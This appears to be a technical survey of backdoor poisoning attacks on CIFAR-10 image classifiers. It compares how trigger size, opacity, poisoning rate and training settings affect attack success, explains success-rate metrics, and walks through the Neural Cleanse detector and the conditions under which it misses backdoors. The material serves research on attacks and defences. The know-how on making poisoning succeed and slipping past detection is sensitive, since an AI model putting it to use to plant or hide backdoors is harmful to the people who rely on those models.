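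### Trigger size, pattern and opacity

Schwarzschild and colleagues varied patch size within each of their two backdoor attacks:

| Patch | Share of the image | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.9% | 86% | 20% |
| 5 by 5 | 2.4% | 97% | 33% |
| 8 by 8 | 6.25% | 100% | 69% |

The original clean-label attack used a 3-by-3 patch and succeeded 86% of the time, while the original hidden-trigger attack used an 8-by-8 patch and succeeded 69% of the time. With a 3-by-3 patch, the hidden-trigger attack's success rate drops to 20%, which widens the gap between the two attacks from 17 to 66 percentage points. Even with equal patch sizes, the attacks differ in other ways, including the network and the number of poisoned images.

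They then swapped the pictures on the patches, resizing each so that both attacks kept their usual patch size. The hidden-trigger attack fell by 8 points to 51%, which implies a starting point of 59%, not the 69% in their main results. The clean-label attack fell from 86% to 2%, so an attack using a 3-by-3 patch in the same place can succeed or fail depending on the picture. One possible reason is that the clean-label attack in this test let a patched training image differ from the original by at most 16 brightness levels. A pattern that loses contrast when shrunk from 64 pixels to nine may be too weak to learn under that limit.

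Li, Bai and colleagues tested triggers from 2 to 12 pixels wide, covering 0.4% to 14% of the image, with 10% of the training set poisoned. Their attacks have no target class, so an attack succeeds whenever the model misclassifies a triggered image. For the dirty-label version, success rose from 82.6% with the smallest trigger to 88.3% with the largest. The attacker assigns labels at random from all ten classes, so one poisoned image in ten keeps its true label by chance. A model that guessed evenly among the classes would be wrong 90% of the time, and even the smallest trigger came close to that level, so the range may understate the effect of size.

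Size seemed to matter more for the clean-label version, where success was 71% at 4 pixels, 78% at 10 and 98% at 12. These figures are less reliable, since the paper notes that this version's results vary considerably between random seeds. The 4.4% reported for 2 pixels is very likely wrong, because the paper also reports 15% success among test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. If those make up 87% of test images, in line with the model's clean accuracy, the overall success rate should be at least 13%.

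The mask norm, the sum of a trigger's opacity values, does not predict success either. Truong and colleagues compared four triggers on three networks, using each class in turn as the target. These are their averages on CIFAR-10, at about 1% of the training set:

| Trigger | Opacity | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, fixed position | 1 | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Black square, random position | 1 | 61% | 53% | 43% |
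| Sine wave over the whole image | 0.1 | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| "Low-variance" pattern over the whole image | 0.5 | 55% | 6% | 16% |

The low-variance pattern comes from directions in which the training images hardly vary. On a 32-by-32 image its mask norm would be 512, five times that of the sine wave, but it was the weakest trigger on every network. Moving the black square without changing its size or colour also weakened the attack, because a fixed position gives the network one simple rule to learn.

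The ranking of the triggers changed with the dataset. On larger flower photographs, the sine wave fell to 24% on ResNet-50, while the fixed square stayed at 75%. A trigger that is strong on CIFAR-10 may be weak on larger images, and vice versa.

The square's size on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. Truong and colleagues describe it as 22 pixels wide and 22 pixels from the top and left edges, but a square that size in that position cannot fit in a 32-pixel image. If they enlarged the images to 224 pixels, the size of their flower photographs, the square covers about 3 by 3 original pixels, or 1% of the area.

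Opacity has a more regular effect. For both whole-image patterns, Truong and colleagues found that higher opacity could increase the success rate considerably, and that the attacks worked best when people could plainly see the pattern. At an opacity of 1, however, the pattern replaces the photograph, so every triggered test image is identical and the success rate can only be 0% or 100%; in one of their runs it was 0%.

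More recently, Yang and colleagues varied the opacity of their dog-face trigger, with "dog" as the target class. Success rose from 88% at an opacity of 0.2 to 97% at 0.4 and 100% at 0.7, while clean accuracy stayed near 91%. Part of the rise may be unrelated to the backdoor, because at high opacity the picture contains part of a dog's face, and even a clean model might sometimes classify it as "dog". Running the same triggered images through a clean model would separate the two effects.

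### Source classes, networks and training

An attacker can take the same number of poisoned images from one source class or from many. Truong and colleagues tested both options on CIFAR-10 with the sine wave trigger. Poisoning images from nine classes gave success rates of 97% on ResNet-50, 73% on NasNet and 85% on NasNet-Mobile. Taking them all from one class gave 58%, 27% and 40%. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network learns the trigger better when it is the only thing that images from many classes have in common.

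Yang and colleagues' results agree for the opaque patch, where poisoning 50 images gave a success rate of 99.9% in the all-to-one attack and 92.2% in the one-to-one attack. The 1-pixel trigger needed six times as many images from a single class. For the blended patch, the one-to-one attack used a lower poisoning rate than the all-to-one attack (2% against 5%) but also had a lower success rate, and it isn't clear how the all-to-one attack would have done at 2%.

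Attack success also depends on the network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the hidden-trigger attack's small AlexNet variant with ResNet-18, success fell from 69% to 18%. The clean-label attack's success fell only from 86% to 80%. Truong and colleagues found ResNet-50 the easiest of their networks to attack with the sine wave, but it also classified poorly, with clean accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 against 93% for NasNet. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of how well each network had learned the task.

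Ordinary training choices can matter more than trigger size or poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalisation, which rescales the colour values, and augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. The success rate of the clean-label attack fell from 86% to 1%, and that of the hidden-trigger attack from 69% to 11%. Cropping can cut off a patch in the corner, and flipping moves it to the other side. Dirty-label attacks seem less affected. Li, Bai and colleagues added their triggers before random flipping, and BadNets still reached a 100% success rate with 10% of the data poisoned.

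CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, which removes another source of variation. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested BadNets on handwritten digits after shrinking some classes. The attacker took images from the small classes and relabelled them as the largest class. With the number of poisoned images held constant, the attack became more successful as the imbalance grew. Part of this could be due to a higher poisoning rate. Cutting nine of ten classes to a two-hundredth of their size shrinks the training set to about a tenth, so the same number of poisoned images makes up nearly ten times the share. But imbalanced data remained more vulnerable when Lin and colleagues held the poisoning rate constant. It takes less poisoning to make a model choose the largest class when it is already biased towards that class. Poisoning rates from CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how many images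 an attacker needs on real, imbalanced data.

### Published settings side by side

The table lists the main CIFAR-10 settings, with poisoning rates converted to shares of the training set where possible. Attacks are all-to-one and dirty-label unless marked otherwise.

| Paper | Trigger | Area | Opacity | Rate | Network | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolouri and colleagues | 5-by-5 patch, one-to-one | 2.4% | 1 | Unclear, perhaps 3.3% | VGG-like | 99.9% |
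| Li, Wang and colleagues | 3-by-3 patch | 0.9% | 1 | 1.8% | ResNet-18 | 95.7% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Hello Kitty | 100% | 0.15 | 1.8% | ResNet-18 | 91.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3-by-3 patch | 0.9% | 1 | 0.1% | ResNet-18 | 99.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3-by-3 patch | 0.9% | 0.2 | 5% | ResNet-18 | 96.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | Black square | About 1% | 1 | About 1% | ResNet-50 | 74% |
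| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 3-by-3 patch, clean-label | 0.9% | Changes of up to 16 levels in training | 1% | Narrow ResNet | 86% of trials |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8-by-8 patch, hidden trigger | 6.25% | 1, at test time only | 1.6% | AlexNet variant | 69% of trials |
| Li, Bai and colleagues | Patch 2 to 12 pixels wide, no target class | 0.4% to 14% | 1 | 10% | ResNet-18 | 83% to 88%, any wrong label |

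The two rows from Yang and colleagues are comparable because they differ only in opacity and poisoning rate, and the experimenters chose the rate to offset the opacity. The two rows from Li, Wang and colleagues share a rate, a network and a training procedure, so they are a fair comparison of a small opaque patch and a faint picture over the whole image. The 4-point gap between them is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one model per attack.

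Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. The 5-by-5 patch in Kolouri and colleagues' work did better than the 3-by-3 patch in Li, Wang and colleagues', but the network, the source classes and probably the rate all differ, so the result is weak evidence about patch size. The row from Li, Bai and colleagues isn't comparable with the others, because it is easier to make a model misclassify an input than to make it choose a particular class.

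Comparing success rates can mislead even when the attacks are very similar. Li, Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used opaque 3-by-3 patches of random colours in a fixed position and trained ResNet-18 with the same optimiser. Li, Wang and colleagues poisoned 18 times as many images but reported a lower success rate, 95.7% against 99.9%. The extra poisoning is unlikely to have weakened the attack, but the training settings also differed. Li, Wang and colleagues made 30 passes over the data in batches of 32 with an initial learning rate of 0.01, while Yang and colleagues made 100 passes in batches of 128 at 0.001. The 95.7% figure also comes from a single model tested on 900 images, while the 99.9% figure is an average over ten models.

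## Calculating attack success rate

An attack success rate is a fraction. The experimenter adds the trigger to a set S of test images, runs the model f on them and counts how many receive the label the attacker wanted:

ASR = (number of images x in S with f(x′) = t) / (number of images in S)

Here x′ is the image with the trigger and t is the target class. Papers often don't specify which images S contains, so two papers can report different rates for the same model.

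### Images already in the target class

Of the 10,000 triggered CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 show airplanes, so if the target class is "airplane", a model that labels those 1,000 images "airplane" is classifying them correctly.

Suppose a removal method makes the repaired model ignore the trigger completely. The model correctly labels 940 of the 1,000 airplanes (94%) and mistakes 54 of the other 9,000 images for airplanes (0.6%). Counting all the images gives an attack success rate of 994/10,000, or 9.9%. Leaving out the airplanes gives 54/9,000, or 0.6%. The first figure wrongly suggests that the backdoor still works on about one image in ten.

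With K classes of equal size, the two versions are related by

ASR(all) = p/K + (1 − 1/K) · ASR(other classes)

where p is the share of triggered target-class images that the model labels correctly. When a backdoor is strong, the versions nearly agree. If 95% of the other images and all of the airplanes go to "airplane", counting everything gives 95.5%. The choice therefore matters little in a table of attacks and a great deal in a table of removal methods. A method that leaves 5% by the stricter count is worse than one that leaves 9.9% by the looser count. The gap can never exceed 1/K, which is 10 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1 point on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

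BackdoorBench excludes target-class images from the attack success rate, as its published results show. Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class, and state that the two rates add up to at most 100%. If target-class images counted, the sum could exceed 100%, because a correctly classified airplane would add to both rates. The repaired model above would then have rates of 9.9% and about 94%, a total of about 104%.

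One failed defence in the supplement to Wu and colleagues confirms that the triggered test set excludes the target class. The defence, ABL, picks out training images that the network learns suspiciously fast and then makes the network unlearn them. It left one BadNets model with 10.00% clean accuracy, a 0.00% success rate and 11.11% robust accuracy. The model evidently gave every image the same non-target label, which is right for 1,000 of 10,000 clean images (10.00%) and 1,000 of 9,000 triggered ones (11.11%). If the triggered set had included the target class, robust accuracy would also have been 10.00%.

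Another public toolbox, THUYimingLi's *BackdoorBox*, sets the metric in its CIFAR-10 defence example to "ASR_NoTarget". The name implies that this metric also excludes images from the target class, and the suffix suggests that experimenters don't always exclude them.

The benchmark code that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues released instead computes scores from 100 batches of poisoned images, with one test image per trial. That image never comes from the target class, meaning the class the attacker wants as output, so no separate exclusion is needed. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues use "target" for the image or class under attack and usually call the attacker's desired output class the "base class". A reader who applied "leave out the target class" to their terms would remove the wrong images.

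### One source class or all of them

In an all-to-one attack, S contains the nine other classes. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker wants the trigger to work on a single source class, so S contains only that class's 1,000 images. The trigger usually works on other classes as well. Researchers call this collateral damage, measured as the share of triggered images from classes other than the source and target that the model classifies as the target.

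Yang and colleagues measured both rates for their one-to-one attacks. Their opaque 3-by-3 patch had a success rate of 92.2% and collateral damage of 54.3%. Testing the same models on all nine non-target classes would give a success rate of (0.922 × 1,000 + 0.543 × 8,000) / 9,000, or 58.5%. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each attack.

| One-to-one attack | Success on the source class | Collateral damage | Rate over nine classes |
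|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 90.5% | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| BadNets, opaque patch | 92.2% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Blend, patch at 0.2 opacity | 90.5% | 41.8% | 47.2% |
| 1-pixel | 93.0% | 36.4% | 42.7% |
| Input-aware | 87.0% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Bpp | 100% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| WaNet | 91.0% | 3.6% | 13.3% |

All seven attacks have success rates between 87% and 100% by the attacker's own measure. Over nine classes, the rates range from 13% to 62%, and Bpp, the most successful attack on its source class, falls to nearly the lowest.

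Collateral damage arises in an ordinary one-to-one attack because every training image with the patch carries the target label, so the network can fit those labels from the patch alone. Yang and colleagues' mixed-label attack adds triggered images that keep their correct labels, so the network must also use the rest of the picture to fit the labels. With 50 of these images alongside the 50 relabelled ones, collateral damage fell from 54% to 25%, while the success rate stayed at 92%.

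A one-to-one attacker may see collateral damage as a flaw, since it makes the backdoor easier to trigger by accident. It also matters for detection, because a one-to-one backdoor that affects other classes is closer to the kind that Neural Cleanse searches for. A success rate measured only on the source class does not show whether other classes are affected.

### Mistakes the model makes anyway

No trigger caused the 54 false airplanes in the worked example. A classifier with 94% accuracy mislabels 6% of its images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 0.7% of the images from other classes to any given target class. At 70% accuracy, which Truong and colleagues got from ResNet-50, the figure would be 3.3%. Real errors are uneven, so this baseline is higher for a target class that the network often confuses with another.

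Some experimenters therefore keep only the test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. Suppose a weak trigger flips 1,000 of the 8,460 images that a 94%-accurate model gets right, and the 54 images it already mistakes for airplanes keep that label. The attack success rate is 1,054/9,000, or 11.7%, without the filter and 1,000/8,460, or 11.8%, with it. The filter barely changes this rate, but after the backdoor is removed, it lowers the repaired model's rate from 0.6% to zero. Filtering with a clean reference model gives every attack the same test set, whereas filtering with each backdoored model gives each attack a different one.

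The success rate measures how many triggered images a model assigns to the target class, while robust accuracy measures how many it assigns to their true class. Both are needed because a model can also assign triggered images to some third class, which isn't a recovery. Wu and colleagues used the SIG stripes to attack a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small tiles, then retrained it on a few clean images. The success rate fell from 92.6% to 0.8%, but robust accuracy was only 25.9%, so the model assigned 73% of the triggered images to a wrong class that the attacker hadn't chosen. Clean accuracy had fallen to 44.5%, so much of the damage wasn't limited to triggered images. The collapsed ABL model is a more extreme case, since it is useless despite having the best possible success rate, zero.

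### A different trigger at test time

The rate also depends on whether the test trigger matches the training trigger. Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets patch between corners and found that, on CIFAR-10, a model trained with the patch in one top corner often responded to it in the other top corner but not in the bottom ones. Random mirroring during training would produce this pattern, because it moves the patch to the opposite side in some images. But the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, so mirroring can't be the whole explanation.

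Chen and colleagues had already raised the success rate by making the pattern more opaque at test time than in training. Wu and colleagues found that making it fainter weakens the blended attack. A model trained with a picture at an opacity of 0.3 did not respond easily to fainter versions of it.

### Crops and flips

A common CIFAR-10 training recipe adds four blank pixels to every side of an image, cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position and mirrors half of the results. Of the 81 possible windows, 25 (31%) contain all of a 3-by-3 patch placed in the bottom right corner, 24 (30%) contain part of it and 32 (40%) contain none of it. With 50 poisoned images, about 15 show the complete patch in any one pass over the data. About 20 have the attacker's label but no trigger, so they are simply mislabelled. Test images are not cropped, so the patch is exactly in the corner, but only one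 of the 81 training windows keeps it there.

Wu and colleagues saw signs of this. In most attacks, the network learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones, but with BadNets it learned the poisoned images more slowly. They suggest that the patch is too small to withstand augmentation. An experimenter can avoid the problem by adding the patch after the crop, but this assumes that the attacker controls the training code.

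Schwarzschild and colleagues found that crops, flips and normalisation together cut the clean-label attack's success rate from 86% to 1%. That result doesn't show how much the crops alone contributed.

Augmentation may also help explain the largest disagreement between two CIFAR-10 results for BadNets. Both experiments used an all-to-one attack with an opaque 3-by-3 patch on 0.1% of the training set. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 99.9%, while Wu and colleagues report 1.2%, barely more than a clean model would score through ordinary misclassification. Wu and colleagues put the patch in the corner, where cropping is most likely to remove it. Yang and colleagues place it at random, so it is often further inside the image and survives more crops. The optimiser and the variant of ResNet-18 also differed, and no experiment separates these possible causes. The attack's name and poisoning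 rate are therefore not enough to predict its success rate.

### Which images carry the trigger

Most experimenters pick the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues compared this with three deliberate strategies, each of which starts by training a clean model and recording its confidence in every class for every training image. The attacker then poisons one of these groups:

- the images with the least confidence in the true label;
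- the images whose confidence is spread most evenly over the classes (maximum entropy);
- the images with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes (minimum margin).

In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, random choice and minimum margin generally beat the other two strategies when 1% of the training set was poisoned. With 10% poisoned, most strategies did about equally well. A likely reason is that 5,000 images include plenty of useful ones however the attacker chooses them, while 500 may not.

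No strategy reliably beat random choice, but at low poisoning rates, two random draws can produce noticeably different backdoors. *Wicked Oddities* reports a similar problem for clean-label attacks. Because some images contribute much more than others, an attacker who chooses at random needs a high poisoning rate to reach a high success rate.

### Network and target class

The choice of network affects the attack success rate most when the trigger is weak. Wu and colleagues varied the width of a white patch on two networks. A one-pixel patch succeeded on 64.6% of test images with PreAct-ResNet18 and 76.4% with VGG-19. With a 3 by 3 pixel patch, the rates were 95.0% and 95.8%, so comparing the networks only on strong triggers would miss the difference.

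Target classes also vary. BackdoorBench targets "airplane" and the BadNets example in *BackdoorBox* targets "automobile", while Yang and colleagues drew a target at random for each model. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates changed greatly when they replaced the fixed class pairs of earlier papers, such as frog and airplane, with random ones. Those pairs came from attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger, so the effect on backdoors could be smaller.

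Some attacks have several target classes. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues choose the target for each source class. A prediction then counts as a success only if it matches the target for that image's own class. If every class has a target other than itself, as when Gu and colleagues relabelled each digit as the next one up, no image already belongs to its target class, so all 10,000 test images count.

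### Seeds, averages and best runs

A rate of 95% over 9,000 test images has a standard error of only 0.2 points. This error applies to one trained model and does not measure variation between training runs. Runs can differ because the random seed sets the network's starting weights, the order of the images and often the choice of poisoned images.

Wu and colleagues used seed 0 for their main results and repeated some of them with five seeds. Without a defence, results generally varied little between seeds. Their later paper, however, describes large fluctuations between repeats of an attack and links them to the random choice of images. Both findings can be true if the fluctuations occur mainly at low poisoning rates.

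Under Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate varied widely between runs. The repair cut it sharply when the detection step found the backdoor, but it stayed high otherwise. If three runs end at 1% and two at 95%, the mean is 38.6%, which is not close to the result of any run. The number of successful repairs is more informative here than the mean.

Reporting only the best run inflates an attack's success rate, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, selection alone adds about 3.5 or 4.6 points. For a method that removes backdoors, the best run is the one with the lowest attack success rate, so reporting only that run makes the rate look too low.

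## Running Neural Cleanse on a ten-class model

After planting a backdoor and measuring its success rate, the experimenter can test whether a detector finds it. Neural Cleanse needs the trained model and some clean, correctly labelled images, but not the poisoned training set or an example of the trigger. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If one trigger is far smaller than the rest, Neural Cleanse flags the model and names that trigger's class as the attacker's likely target.

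### Searching for the smallest trigger

To search for a trigger for class t, Wang and colleagues take the mask-and-pattern formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ and look for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image and |m| is the mask norm. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, averaged over the clean images. For a single image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives class t, so it is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 2.3 at 10% and 6.9 at 0.1%. Gradient descent adjusts only the trigger, not the model's weights. On CIFAR-10, the trigger has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values.

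The two terms conflict. A fully opaque mask could turn every picture into the same airplane, which would bring the cross-entropy close to zero but give a norm of 1,024. An empty mask has a norm of zero but changes no predictions. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms. At λ = 0.01, adding ten to the mask's norm reduces the total loss only if it lowers the average cross-entropy by more than 0.1.

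With one fixed λ, the search might find a trigger that works on 99% of images for one class and another that works on 80% for a second class, and comparing their sizes would mean little. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to class t. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

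Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the released code for this search, adjusts λ as follows:

1. λ starts at zero, so the search first finds a trigger that works, whatever its size.
2. After ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, λ takes a starting value that the user has chosen.
3. From then on, ten successful steps in a row multiply λ by 1.5, and ten unsuccessful ones divide it by about 1.84.
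4. The code keeps the smallest mask from any step with at least 99% success.
5. The search ends when it runs out of steps. It ends earlier if λ has moved in both directions and no step among the last 20 has cut the smallest norm by more than 1%.

If no step reaches a 99% success rate, λ stays at zero and the code returns the last mask. The optimization never penalized that mask's size, but the code still compares its norm with the other nine. An experimenter can catch this by recording each class's success rate next to its norm.

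If an opaque 3-by-3 trigger works on at least 99% of the images, the target class is guaranteed to have a mask of norm 9 that meets the threshold. Many of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier succeed on only 85% to 97%, so the smallest mask that meets the threshold may be larger than the attacker's. Even when a small mask exists, gradient descent may not find it.

### From ten norms to a verdict

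Suppose the ten searches return these norms, with the backdoored class first: 9, 38, 41, 44, 47, 50, 52, 55, 60 and 66. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Wang and colleagues test whether the 9 is an outlier using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a single extreme value barely affects. With a mean of 46.2 and a standard deviation of 15.6, the 9 lies 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. This understates how unusual it is, because the 9 itself lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

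The median of the ten norms is 48.5, halfway between 47 and 50. The distances from the median, from smallest to largest, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 10.5, 11.5, 17.5 and 39.5. The median of these distances, the MAD, is 7.0.

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 times the standard deviation. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation and gives 10.4 here. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation, so the backdoored class has an index of 39.5 / 10.4, or 3.8. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an index above 2 and a norm below the median.

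That condition is easy to leave out of a new implementation. If the largest norm were 80 instead of 66, its anomaly index would be 3.0, although a large norm only means that it takes a large trigger to make the model predict that class.

If the backdoored class had a norm of 30 and everything else stayed the same, its index would be 1.8. Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor because 30 is above the cut-off of 27.7 in this example, even though it is still the smallest of the ten norms.

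The cut-off depends on the norms of the other nine classes. If the backdoored class stays at 9 but the others are 20, 28, 36, 44, 53, 60, 70, 82 and 95, the median is still 48.5, but the scaled deviation rises to 31.1 and the index is only 1.3. No trigger could be small enough to stand out in this model, since even a norm of zero would have an index of 1.6. In general, the unscaled MAD must be below about 34% of the median for any class's norm to be small enough to reach an index of 2. Whether a backdoored model is flagged therefore depends as much on how widely the norms of its ordinary classes vary as on the attack.

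The test fails with two classes. The median lies midway between the two norms, so both distances from it equal the MAD and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, as Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. With ten classes the index can vary, but the MAD is still calculated from only ten norms.

The norms of ordinary classes also depend on what the photographs look like. Every class has some trigger, because a network that has learned to recognise airplanes will respond to a picture of an airplane pasted over a frog. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse, run on CIFAR-10, reconstructed a pattern for "airplane" that looked like an airplane, although no attacker had planted it. The paper links this to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool an untampered network on many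 images, because both searches optimise the same loss. Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor only if the planted trigger is clearly smaller than these natural ones.

### False flags among ten classes

A value from a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean about 2.3% of the time. If the ten norms of a clean model were independent draws from such a distribution, the chance of falsely flagging at least one class would be 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%. If the test also flagged unusually large norms, that chance would rise to about 37%.

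The 21% false-flag rate is calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes the norms are independent, although all ten come from one network. It also leaves out the error in the detector's estimates of the median and the spread. The detector computes both from the same ten norms, so an accidentally low spread raises every index at once. The shape of the norms' distribution matters too, and the calculation doesn't account for it. Norms can't be negative, and if they have a long tail of large values and few very small ones, false flags will be rarer than 21%.

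Published results are mixed. For the 43 classes of the German traffic-sign set (GTSRB), the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 63%, and *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean MobileNet models trained on it. For the 1,283 classes of YouTube Face, about 29 classes of a clean model should fall below the cut-off, but none did in Wang and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 1.32 for a clean model. This is unremarkable, because the smallest of ten normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Measuring how often clean CIFAR-10 models exceed 2 would require testing many of them.

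The threshold is also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues state that a class with an index above 2 has an over 95% probability of being an outlier. Qiu and colleagues restate this as a 95% probability that the model has a backdoor, which doesn't follow. If one model in ten has a backdoor, and the detector flags all of those and 21% of the clean models, only about 35% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

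### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The gap persisted when they replaced the training images with half of the test images, so the method does not need the training data.

These results are weaker evidence for CIFAR-10 than they may appear, because they cover only one backdoored model per attack and dataset, and only the handwritten digits (MNIST) have ten classes. The digit classifier had four layers and was trained on greyscale images. By the calculation above, a single clean ten-class model would avoid a false flag 79% of the time anyway.

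Neural Cleanse also flagged classes that no attacker had targeted: 23 in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in the model with the Trojan square. Both models are still correctly identified as backdoored, but the defender of the YouTube Face model has 24 classes to examine instead of one. Wang and colleagues regard these flags as a useful warning because the classes are easier to reach than others, and they report that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. That view is reasonable for someone protecting a model, but in a comparison of detectors, a flag on a clean model is still an error.

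The number of false flags also depended on how Wang and colleagues ran the search. They devised a faster version for models with many classes, which is unnecessary for CIFAR-10's ten. It stops each search early, then finishes only the searches for the 100 classes with the smallest masks so far, plus 100 random classes to estimate the spread. On YouTube Face, this cut the running time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The index barely changed (3.92 against 3.91), but false flags fell from 23 to 9.

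The search reconstructs a trigger as well as testing whether the model has a backdoor, and Wang and colleagues compared each reconstructed trigger with the attacker's. They also identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each of the two triggers and measured the overlap between these sets, where 1 means the sets are identical.

| Model | Attacker's norm | Recovered norm | Recovered share | Neuron overlap |
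|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white square | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB, white square | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face, white square | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig, white square | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 0.12 |

The triggers recovered for the four white squares were in the right place and looked roughly like the originals, although some pixels were missing and others were coloured. The penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. For the two Trojan models, the recovered triggers looked unlike the originals and relied on mostly different neurons. All six recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

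For the Trojan models, the mismatch helped detection because the recovered masks were much smaller than the planted ones, which made them easier to distinguish from the masks of ordinary classes. The mismatch matters more for removal, because a repair based on the wrong pattern may leave the real trigger working.

### Large triggers, several targets and deep networks

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, the target class's norm fell within the range of the other classes and the index dropped below 2. On MNIST the limit was 18% of the image, less than half the limit on YouTube Face. Their explanation is that with more classes, it takes a larger mask to make the model misclassify images from all the other classes as an ordinary class, so a planted trigger can be larger and still have a smaller norm than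 that mask.

On a CIFAR-10 image, 18% is about 184 pixels. BackdoorBench's default Hello Kitty blend exceeds that, with a mask norm of 204.8, while a 3-by-3 patch is far below it. The limit for digit images is only a rough guide for photographs, because detection depends on the size of the ordinary classes' masks, which varies with the images and the network.

Neural Cleanse can also fail when a model has several backdoors with different target classes. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 backdoored classes out of 10 on MNIST and 24 out of 65 on PubFig, but on GTSRB detection became very difficult beyond 8 out of 43. The worked example shows why. If the three smallest norms are 9, 10 and 11 and the other seven stay as they were, the scaled deviation rises from 10.4 to 13.3, and all three classes still have indices of about 2.8 or more. If the fourth-smallest norm then becomes 12, the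 scaled deviation jumps to 21.5 and the highest index falls to 1.8, so none of the four classes stands out as an outlier.

An attack that gives every class its own target, like the one by Gu and colleagues on digits, leaves no ordinary class for comparison. Wang and colleagues note that the search still works when many classes have backdoors. In their GTSRB tests, it recovered the right trigger for each backdoored class, and these triggers all had smaller norms than the patterns reconstructed for ordinary classes. A person inspecting the ten reconstructed patterns could notice ten neat squares even when the anomaly index flags no class.

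Other changes to the trigger made less difference. Replacing the white squares with squares of randomly coloured pixels still gave indices above 2 on all four datasets that Wang and colleagues attacked themselves. When they planted nine squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, one run recovered only one of them, so someone repairing the model would still have to account for the other eight.

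The 2019 tests did not reveal that network depth limits Neural Cleanse. Qiu and colleagues ran the original code on four large networks, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image, which on CIFAR-10 is a white square 6 pixels wide. All the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. For each network and dataset, they trained one clean and one backdoored model. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It judged the other three backdoored CIFAR-10 models clean. On GTSRB, it flagged both models for two networks and neither model for the other two.

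In the deeper networks, the recovered triggers tended to look like objects from the target class. The attacker's own square gave each backdoored CIFAR-10 model a mask of norm 36 that worked on over 99% of images. Either the search settled on a larger natural trigger instead of the square, or the natural triggers in these networks were about as small as the square. The published indices don't show which explanation is right. With one pair of models per case, they also can't show how often Neural Cleanse fails on a network such as ResNet-101, but they are a reason not to assume that a result from a four-layer digit classifier holds for deeper networks.

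### Searching pair by pair for one-to-one attacks

The standard search looks for a trigger that works on images from every class. A trigger planted for a single source class may fall far short of the 99% requirement. In the one-to-one attacks described earlier, collateral damage was about 54% for the opaque 3-by-3 patch and under 3% for Bpp. To reach 99%, the search has to extend the planted trigger or find a different one, which brings the target class's norm closer to those of the other classes.

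Wang and colleagues propose running a separate search for each ordered pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class, and then applying the same outlier test to the norms from all the pairs. For CIFAR-10 this means 90 searches instead of 10. They tested the method on an MNIST model with a backdoor for one pair and detected the backdoor. They estimate that searching every pair multiplies the computation needed for detection by the number of classes. They suggest a divide-and-conquer scheme that would multiply it only by the logarithm of that number, but leave testing it to future work.

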